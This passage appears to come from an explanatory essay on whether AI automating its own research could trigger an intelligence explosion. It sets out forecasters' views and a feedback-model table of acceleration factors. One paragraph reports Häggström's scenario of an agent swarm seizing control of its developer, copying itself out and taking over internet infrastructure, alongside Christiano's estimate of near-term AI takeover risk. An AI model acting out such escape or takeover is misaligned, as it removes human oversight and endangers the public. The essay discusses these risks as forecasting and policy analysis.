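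The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such tasks to persist. On Anthropic's chart of research automation, the highest level was still at zero in September. Narayanan argues that even if AI took over every task that someone can specify, people would still have to do the hard-to-describe work between tasks. He points to software companies, where AI now often writes nearly all the code but releases have sped up only moderately.

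The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepts part of this in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Yet he also thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He changed his mind partly because AI has advanced so quickly in fields where a computer can check the answers. A computer can check some AI research too, since a training run shows whether a method lowered the loss, but the choice of which method to try is much harder to score.

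### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam expects AI to progress very rapidly by the standards of almost any other technology, and he accepts that AI already helps to improve itself. But he argues that the gains shrink at every step between an impressive number, such as the amount of code AI writes, and a better model. Much of the extra code adds little to research, and faster research then runs into harder problems.

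He also argues that the industry has needed exponentially more resources to keep progressing at the same pace. If so, some of the help from AI replaces growth in staff and chips that companies would otherwise have needed, without speeding up progress. Cotra's estimate of the labour uplift depends on the same effect, although she draws a far more urgent conclusion.

Naam published this case in September, when he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, weakens that part of his argument, at least for Anthropic. Google's steady capability index and the smaller speed-up across all developers still support it. In November, Naam added that the *AI 2027* scenario had overestimated the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. He estimates that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those OpenAI reports from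 its own work and 114 times Google's.

These ratios show that AI is much less reliable at real research than the scenario supposed. They are weaker evidence of how strong the loop is, because agents that fail often can still speed up research if researchers can easily discard the failures. Naam warns that he could be wrong and that the question needs better data.

### Christiano's case for very rapid progress

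In an interview published in November (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. He recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke in the interview as a private citizen.

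Christiano argues that AI trained entirely inside a data centre, with no experience of the outside world, could still develop abilities that leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, the loop would not have to wait for AI to gain that experience, which is slow. He also expects AI systems to do much of the work of solving alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, during the explosion.

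Häggström (2026) describes a scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short* in which a swarm of agents gains control of the company that built it, copies itself elsewhere and takes over internet infrastructure with billions of copies. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a meaningful risk of AI taking over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until their security and alignment work catches up.

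Christiano stresses that the timing is highly uncertain, and his one in three estimate is a personal judgement about a different event from a three-year leap by June. If the risk were constant over the year, a one in three chance would imply about 18 per cent for the first six months. An accelerating loop would put more of the risk in the second half of the year. A very capable system in late 2027 could result from a leap that begins after June, so his forecast allows for much slower progress in the first six months.

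Experts who disagree about the loop can hold closer views than their reputations suggest. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50 per cent. Both agreed that the difference was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

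### Running the loop from today's pace

The feedback model can show what r would have to be for a three-year leap. Suppose that progress starts at twice the ordinary rate, that AI already does all the research, and that labour is the only input to it. Software's rate of improvement then changes in proportion to

G^(1 − 1/r),

where G is the gain in software efficiency since the start. The table adds the usual doubling of training compute over six months.

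| r | Where the value comes from | Ordinary progress in six months | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Upper value implied by Naam | 6 months | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | Bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range | 8 months | 1.3 |
| 1 | Loop just sustains itself | 12 months | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | Middle of Davidson and Houlden's range | 14 months | 2.3 |
| 2 | Upper part of their range | 25 months | 4.2 |
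| 2.2 | Needed for a three-year leap | 37 months | 6.2 |

The lowest rows are somewhat too pessimistic because the calculation leaves out new staff and the extra experiments that new chips allow. With an r of 1.7, progress would reach six times the ordinary rate by the end of the six months, but the total for the period would fall short of three years. With an r of 3.6, the top of the range, the leap would take less than five months.

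These results are generous, since people still do part of the research and experiments still need chips. If compute for experiments counts as much as labour, as in the earlier formula, the loop needs an r above 2 merely to accelerate on fixed hardware. Even an r of 3.6 then gives only about 14 months of progress, or 17 if the supply of compute for experiments grows as usual. (Some estimates of r may already allow for scarce compute, in which case this counts part of the limit twice.)

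The answer therefore depends most on whether extra research labour can replace experiments. If it can, a high r could produce several years of progress soon after full automation. Otherwise, even full automation tomorrow would probably not produce that much progress by June.

A simple extension of the recent trend also falls short of several years of progress. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated the speed-up factor for coding by measuring how quickly the part above 1 doubles. The AI Futures Project's factors for overall progress are 1.2 for May and 1.7 for November, so the part above 1 grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. Another six months at that rate would bring the factor to about 3.5 and average 2.4 over the period, which amounts to 14 months of progress.

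For the speed-up to average 6 over the six months, the part above 1 would have to double every 1.3 months, and progress would be more than 17 times the ordinary rate by the end. By the earlier formula, the labour uplift would have to rise from about 7 to about 1,500, so people would be doing less than a thousandth of the original work.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. After two months, progress would be about three times the ordinary rate on the path to a three-year leap, compared with just over twice on the recent trend. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish the two paths that soon.
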